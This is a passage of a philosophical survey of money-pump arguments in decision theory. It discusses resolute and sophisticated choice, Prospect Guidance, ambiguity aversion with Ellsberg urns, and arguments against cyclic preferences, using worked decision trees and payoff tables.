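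Gustafsson denies that rationality requires the agent to keep to her plan. When she made it, her only objection to Oslo less $100 was that she could have Oslo for free. By the last offer, Oslo is no longer available for free, so that objection no longer applies. A defender can reply that the plan protects her from paying $100 for a job she has just refused when it was free. But Gustafsson thinks that if she does pay, her mistake was refusing the free offer. Resolute choice does not require her to act against any preference here, so it seems more reasonable than it does at the swap, but this does not show that she must be resolute.

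### Judging each choice by itself

Rabinowicz takes a position between McClennen and Gustafsson. He regards resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have to different degrees and can improve with practice. It is usually easier to keep to a plan for an hour than for a year. Resoluteness is useful, but he denies that rationality requires it. Each decision belongs to the agent at a particular time, so whether it is rational depends on her beliefs and values at that time. If she can't control what she will do tomorrow, she has to take that into account today, but her lack of control doesn't make today's decision mistaken.

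He therefore recommends what he calls wise choice. The agent first asks which plans she would carry out if she adopted them, and then picks the best of those. She allows that adopting a plan may affect her later choices, whereas a sophisticated agent assumes it won't and McClennen's resolute agent assumes it will.

Suppose two people hold the ticket and have the same preferences. One is sure that she would keep to a plan to refuse both offers, so she adopts it and pays nothing. The other expects to give in and take the million, so she pays $100. According to Rabinowicz, both can be rational. The second person would benefit from more self-control, but a lack of it does not make her decision irrational. (Because the fee is so small, even someone with a good deal of self-control may choose the buy-out.)

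Gustafsson would say that both people have irrational preferences and only one has found a way to avoid the consequences. He needs to show that the first person is irrational when she turns down the million, since otherwise her preferences have not forced her into any mistake. Rabinowicz's view partly supports him. If rationality depends on what she values at the time, she can't justify refusing the million just by pointing out that the plan was good when she made it. She has to value keeping the coin toss more when the exploiter makes his offer. McClennen thinks a sincere commitment can change what she values in this way, while Gustafsson thinks such a change either removes the preferences he is attacking or gives her a concern that no rational person would have.

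## Arguments for Independence that do not need backward induction

McClennen's claim that money pumps work only through backward induction is true of Gustafsson's pump with the ticket. The agent pays $100 because she predicts that she would later swap an even chance of $3 million (B) for $1 million (A). But other arguments for Independence don't require her to predict anything. In some, she has nothing to decide until the chance event has been resolved, and in another she loses money because she doesn't look ahead.

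### One choice, after chance has moved

The simplest of these arguments comes from the 2020 paper in which Gustafsson separates the versions of Independence. It uses the tree from Hammond's argument, which is the ticket pump without the buy-out. If the event E occurs, which has probability two thirds, the agent chooses between A and B. Otherwise she gets nothing (C). This is the only choice she can face in the tree. She prefers A to B, but BpC to ApC.

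Gustafsson calls this a sequential dominance argument, meaning an argument that certain preferences would force an agent to act against her own preference in some sequence of choices and chance events. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent can still reach. His main premise, the Principle of Prospect Guidance, says that if she has two plans available at a node and prefers the prospect of one to that of the other, she does not follow the one whose prospect she likes less. The principle also applies at chance nodes, because she can have a plan before she has anything to decide.

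1. Before chance moves, the plan to take A has the prospect ApC and the plan to take B has the prospect BpC. She prefers BpC, so the principle forbids her to follow the plan to take A.
2. If E occurs, her only remaining plans are to take A and to take B. She prefers A, so the principle forbids her to take B.
3. If E occurs, she has to take one or the other, so she violates the principle whatever she does.

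Following a plan here means that she would choose as it specifies if she got the chance, so she violates the principle even if E never occurs.

The only other premise is the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, which the money pumps also need. Nobody has to pay a fee, and the argument supports the weak version of Independence without assuming that the agent reasons backward. (Gustafsson suggests limiting both principles to cases with finitely many options. If someone could name any sum of money and receive it, she would always have a better plan than the one she followed, even if she maximised expected utility.)

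One might object that she doesn't choose between plans at the start, since chance moves first. Gustafsson replies that we could add an earlier choice between facing this tree and taking ApC. She would take A if E occurred, so she ends up with ApC either way, although she could have had BpC. This holds whether or not she foresees that she would take A.

Someone who shares Levi's view of the dean's offers might object instead that the plan to take B is not available, because the agent would not carry it out. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent can follow it intentionally, meaning she can intend to choose as it specifies and then do so. By this standard the plan to take B is available, since only her preference for A stops her from following it.

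Prospect Guidance is more demanding than the Principle of Unexploitability, the premise it replaces. That principle forbids an agent only to pay knowingly for what she could have kept for free. Prospect Guidance forbids her to end up with any prospect that she liked less at the start than another she could have had. In this tree, she takes $1 million instead of tossing a coin for $3 million, and half the time she is better off for it. A critic may object to giving an exploiter $100 for nothing without objecting to this choice.

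### Raiffa's coin

Gustafsson's related argument against the Allais and Ellsberg preferences generalises one in Howard Raiffa's 1968 lectures on decision analysis. For the Allais gambles, Gustafsson's argument uses the pump described earlier, but without the offer before the coin toss. The reason the coin matters is easier to see with Ellsberg's urn.

The agent again prefers a $100 bet on red to one on black, and one on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. Someone tosses a fair coin before the ball is drawn. If it lands heads, she gets a bet on black and can swap it for a bet on red for $1. If it lands tails, she gets a bet on red or yellow and can swap it for a bet on black or yellow for $1. She accepts the swap in either case if she cares enough about known odds to pay the dollar.

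| Ball drawn | Refuse either swap (heads, tails) | Accept either swap (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $0, $100 | $99, −$1 |
| Black | $100, $0 | −$1, $99 |
| Yellow | $0, $100 | −$1, $99 |

Whatever the colour of the ball, the plan to refuse gives her an even chance of $100 or nothing, and the plan to accept gives her an even chance of $99 or a loss of $1. Refusing therefore offers the same odds, with each outcome a dollar better. She can't defend the plan to accept by saying that she dislikes unknown odds, because both plans have known odds before the toss. The mixture of black and yellow balls affects her chances only after the coin has landed.

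The argument again relies on Prospect Guidance and Preferential Invulnerability. It also assumes that the agent would pay some small fee for what she prefers, and it uses the dominance principle, by which she should prefer the plan to refuse. Raiffa used similar reasoning earlier, in a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's article, but Gustafsson notes that Raiffa's version did not involve a violation of dominance.

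In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Gustafsson counted this tree as a money pump if the fees go to an exploiter. He later dropped that label because the agent does not always lose. If the coin lands heads and the ball is red, for example, she gets $99 instead of nothing.

### Whether a resolute agent can meet the demand

A resolute agent satisfies Prospect Guidance before the chance event is resolved. She prefers BpC, so she plans to take B if E occurs, and she keeps to that plan. But the principle applies again when she chooses between A and B. If she still prefers A, she violates the principle by taking B as planned. If the plan has changed her preference, as McClennen thinks it can, she satisfies the principle at both nodes but no longer has the pair of preferences that violates Independence.

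The sequential dominance argument therefore does not need backward induction, but it still assumes decision-tree separability. Prospect Guidance includes this assumption because it compares only the plans that are still available at each node.

It also combines two standards that *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* said no single account of an agent's ends could support. One is to do well by her preferences between the prospects open to her now, and the other is to do well by her preferences between those open to her at the start. *Money-Pump Arguments* asks in a footnote why we cannot adopt both. The two standards never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, and a conflict for anyone else may just show that her preferences are irrational.

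This is a fair reply to the complaint that the standards are inconsistent, but it gives a critic no reason to accept both. A resolute agent can say that once she has run the risk of getting nothing, her preferences at the start still determine what she should do. Someone who thinks that only present preferences count can say that she should take A, whatever she preferred earlier. Only an agent who satisfies Independence can be sure of meeting both standards, but the two sides disagree about whether rationality requires her to meet both.

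### Learning whether the balls match

Elga and Gustafsson show that an agent who dislikes unknown odds can foresee a change in her own preferences, and that this exposes her to money pumps. Their argument does not use Prospect Guidance.

The dislike can seem reasonable. Elga and Gustafsson imagine a patient who must choose between three medical procedures, each of which will either cure or kill her. Doctors have studied one of them thoroughly and know that it has a 50% chance of success. The other two are new, and she knows only that exactly one of them would work for her. If she prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones, she is averse to ambiguity.

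In the version with two urns, the agent prefers a $100 bet on the known urn to one on the unknown urn, whether the colour is red or black. The bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Both red | Both black | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red, unknown urn | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Black, known urn | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
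| Black, unknown urn | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

If she learned that the balls match, she would be indifferent between the urns for either colour. If she learned that they differ, she could not prefer the known urn for both colours, because a bet on red from either urn would pay the same as a bet on black from the other. So for at least one colour, she prefers the known urn now but would like the unknown urn at least as much whichever she learned. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal. The proof requires that she not ignore either possibility, and she doesn't. If she ignored the possibility of a match, for example, she would treat a bet on red from the known urn just like a bet on black from the unknown urn. Her preference for the known urn on red would then imply a preference for the unknown urn on black, which she doesn't have.

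To turn the reversal into a loss, suppose the colour is red and she values the bet on the known urn at $50 and the bet on the unknown urn at $40. In the tree for sophisticated agents, she holds the bet on the known urn less $1 and can pay another $1 to keep it. She foresees that she would otherwise swap it for the bet on the unknown urn, so she compares $48 with $40 and pays.

Their companion tree works against agents who don't look ahead. Such an agent starts with the bet on the unknown urn plus $1. An exploiter offers to swap this for the bet on the known urn minus $1. After she learns whether the balls match, he offers to swap that for the bet on the unknown urn, with no money added or subtracted.

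A myopic agent prefers a bet worth $49 to one worth $41, so she makes the first trade. A naive agent makes it too, because her favorite plan is to get the bet on the known urn and keep it. Both accept the later swap, whatever they have learned. They end up with their original bet and $1 less, whichever balls come out of the urns.

In this tree, a sophisticated agent keeps her original bet because she foresees that trading it would leave her with the same bet without the extra dollar. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that naive agents who dislike ambiguity can make choices that leave them worse off whatever happens, but they claimed that sophisticated choice avoids this problem. Elga and Gustafsson's tree for sophisticated agents is a counterexample to that claim.

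Their result has limits, most of which they state themselves. They assume that the agent will pay something to avoid unknown odds. If she prefers known odds only as a tie-breaker, she won't pay any fee, but then she also behaves like some expected utility maximisers. If her preferences are incomplete, the exploiter needs Gustafsson's separate pump for Completeness. They offer no new criticism of resolute choice but refer readers to earlier ones.

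They also say that inferring irrationality from money pumps requires a companion result showing that suitable preferences are safe from them. If every possible set of preferences led to a sure loss in some tree, such a loss would not count against any particular set. *Money-Pump Arguments* maintains that expected utility maximisers who use foresight can avoid exploitation even in infinite series of offers. Elga and Gustafsson say that a full argument would also have to address the many general objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

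### A companion tree for the ticket

The companion tree can also be adapted to the agent who prefers A to B but BpC to ApC. This adaptation is not in their paper, but her preferences fit the pattern the tree requires. She now prefers BpC to ApC, but whatever she learns about E, she would like what ApC gives her at least as much as what BpC gives her. If she learns that E has occurred, she will prefer A to B, and if she learns that it has not, she gets nothing either way.

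She starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if E occurs, plus $100 in cash (ApC plus $100). An exploiter will make her up to two offers, and she knows about both:

- Before anyone knows whether E occurs, he offers her BpC in exchange for the ticket and the $100.
- If she accepts and E occurs, he offers her $1 million in place of the coin toss.

Both tickets depend on the same event E.

| Plan | E occurs | E does not occur |
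|---|---|---|
| Refuse the trade | $1,000,100 | $100 |
| Accept the trade, keep the coin toss | $3,000,000 or $0 | $0 |
| Accept the trade, then take the million | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If she is myopic, she compares BpC with ApC plus $100, prefers BpC and trades. When E occurs, she compares the million with the coin toss and takes the million. If she is naive, she also trades, because keeping the coin toss is the plan she likes best, but she abandons that plan when E occurs. Either way, she ends up $100 worse off than if she had refused the trade, whether or not E occurs.

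The loss could be much larger. In the simple model from earlier, she values BpC at $600,000 and ApC at $400,000, so she would pay almost $200,000 for the trade. If E occurred, she would pay almost another $100,000 for the swap.

This money pump exploits a violation of Independence, and the agent does not use backward induction at any point. Taken literally, McClennen's premise that a pump works only on someone who reasons backward is therefore false for Independence as well as for IIA. Backward induction would protect her from the pump, because she would foresee taking the million, conclude that the trade would leave her with ApC and no extra $100, and refuse it.

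On its own, this tree has the weakness of the standard pump against cyclic preferences, since it works only on someone who fails to use what she knows. But an agent who does look ahead loses money in the pump with the ticket. The two trees together create a dilemma:

| Way of choosing | Pump with the ticket | Companion tree |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic or naive | Pays nothing, ends up with ApC | Loses $100, ends up with ApC |
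| Sophisticated | Pays $100 to keep BpC | Refuses the trade, loses nothing |
| Resolute | Keeps BpC without paying | Trades for BpC and keeps it |

A defender of her preferences can't answer the argument by rejecting backward induction, because an agent who doesn't predict her later choices loses money in the companion tree. Recommending backward induction doesn't help either. The argument doesn't assume that either way of choosing is the rational one, only that she will take A over B when the time comes. A resolute agent would not take A, so she can't be exploited in either tree. In the companion tree, she gives up the cash for a prospect she prefers and then keeps it. An expected utility maximiser can't be exploited either. If she prefers A to B, she prefers ApC to BpC and has no reason to trade. If she prefers B to A, she may trade, but she will then keep the coin toss.

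An agent could combine the two ways of choosing by looking ahead only in the companion tree, and she would then pay nothing in either tree. But she would need a reason to ignore in one tree the kind of prediction she relies on in the other. If she refuses the buy-out while expecting to take the million later, she knowingly accepts ApC when she could have had BpC for $100.

*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a more principled proposal, Arif Ahmed's self-regulation, under which an agent should avoid, if she can, any option that might lead her to a prospect she would not have picked from a list of all her plans. The rule doesn't help with the ticket. She would pick BpC from the list, but paying gives her BpC less $100 and refusing leads to ApC. She cannot avoid both, so the rule excludes neither, and she still prefers to pay.

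A similar pair of trees works against the farmer who minimises her worst regret and thereby violates IIA. If she looks ahead, she already pays in the tree where the contract z disappears. In the companion tree, also a constructed example, she starts with y plus 0.1. The dealer offers to swap it for x or z. If she takes x, he withdraws z and offers to swap x for y.

While z is on offer, the worst regrets are 14.9 for y plus 0.1, 10 for x and 26.1 for z. She therefore takes x if she is myopic. She also takes x if she is naive, because keeping it is the best complete plan. Once z is gone, her worst regret is 6 with x and 5 with y, so she swaps back to y and has lost 0.1 whatever the weather. If she looked ahead, she would keep what she had. As before, she could avoid the loss in both trees by continuing to count z after the dealer has withdrawn it, but this would violate separability.

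### Two arguments about cyclic preferences

Philosophers have also looked for arguments against cyclic preferences that avoid backward induction. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) instead uses dominance reasoning, which shows that an option is better whatever the agent does at her other choices.

His example is Jones, who prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. In the usual pump she would hold one pint at a time. Dougherty gives her a pint of each flavour, so that the seller can offer all three trades regardless of what she does about the others. He offers strawberry for vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. The table shows the first trade:

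| Later trades she accepts | If she accepts the first trade | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Only chocolate for strawberry | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Only vanilla for chocolate | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Neither | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

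In every row, if she accepts, she gets an extra pint of strawberry and gives up a pint of vanilla and the fee. She prefers that, so she accepts regardless of what she expects to do later. The same reasoning applies to the other trades. She ends up with the three pints she started with, minus the fee, even if she foresaw this outcome.

Jones need not trust her future rationality, so Binmore's objection about choices after a mistake does not apply. But Dougherty needs two other assumptions, one of which is that Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. He admits that his argument does not work against Smith, whose preferences are cyclic when she has one pint but transitive when she has at least two, and he sees no way to extend it to her. The upfront pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz does not need preferences to stay constant in this way, because its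 agent ends up with only one of the options.

His other assumption is that her choices do not influence one another. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare the three pints less the fee with the three pints and no fee. She would then refuse. Dougherty says the assumption holds if her choices don't change her preferences and she bases each choice only on those preferences. This excludes a resolute agent, who may refuse a trade because she has planned to refuse them all.

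Dougherty's method doesn't carry over to the ticket. Paying $100 for the buy-out is better than refusing it if the agent would later take the million, but worse if she would keep the coin toss. Neither option is better in both cases, so she has to predict her later choice. In the companion tree, too, the trade is an improvement only if she would keep B.

Gustafsson went further in 2013 and tried to do without a series of choices. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, sets out the argument using the dean's three contracts. The candidate prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the dean offers him all three at once. Whichever he picks, he prefers another. He therefore acts against his preferences in a single choice, so foreseeing later offers or making a plan doesn't help him.

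Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects that a single choice cannot reveal a cycle. If the candidate picks A from the three options, then A is what he most prefers, and his choice does not show that he prefers C to A. He must have made several choices to have cyclic preferences, so the argument needs a series of choices after all. But this assumes that preferences are whatever a person's choices reveal, a view Piper rejects elsewhere. If preferences are judgements about which option is more desirable, the candidate can hold all three cyclic preferences at once without having chosen anything.

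Levy's objection, which does not depend on that view, is that the candidate's preferences between pairs of contracts may not determine what he prefers when all three are available. Someone who would choose Rome over mountaineering, mountaineering over staying at home, and home over Rome might happily choose Rome from all three. Gustafsson had answered a similar objection by saying that we need not know which option the candidate would choose, because whichever he chose, he would prefer another. Levy replies that Gustafsson is judging a choice from three options by preferences that may apply only to pairs.

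To close the gap, Gustafsson could assume that someone who rejects an option from a pair may not choose it from a larger menu. Levy notes that Sen's property alpha (IIA) seems enough. The single-choice argument therefore assumes one of the two axioms McClennen disputed. It also cannot support the other, since someone with the Allais preferences can rank all her prospects from best to worst and pick from any menu an option to which she prefers no other.
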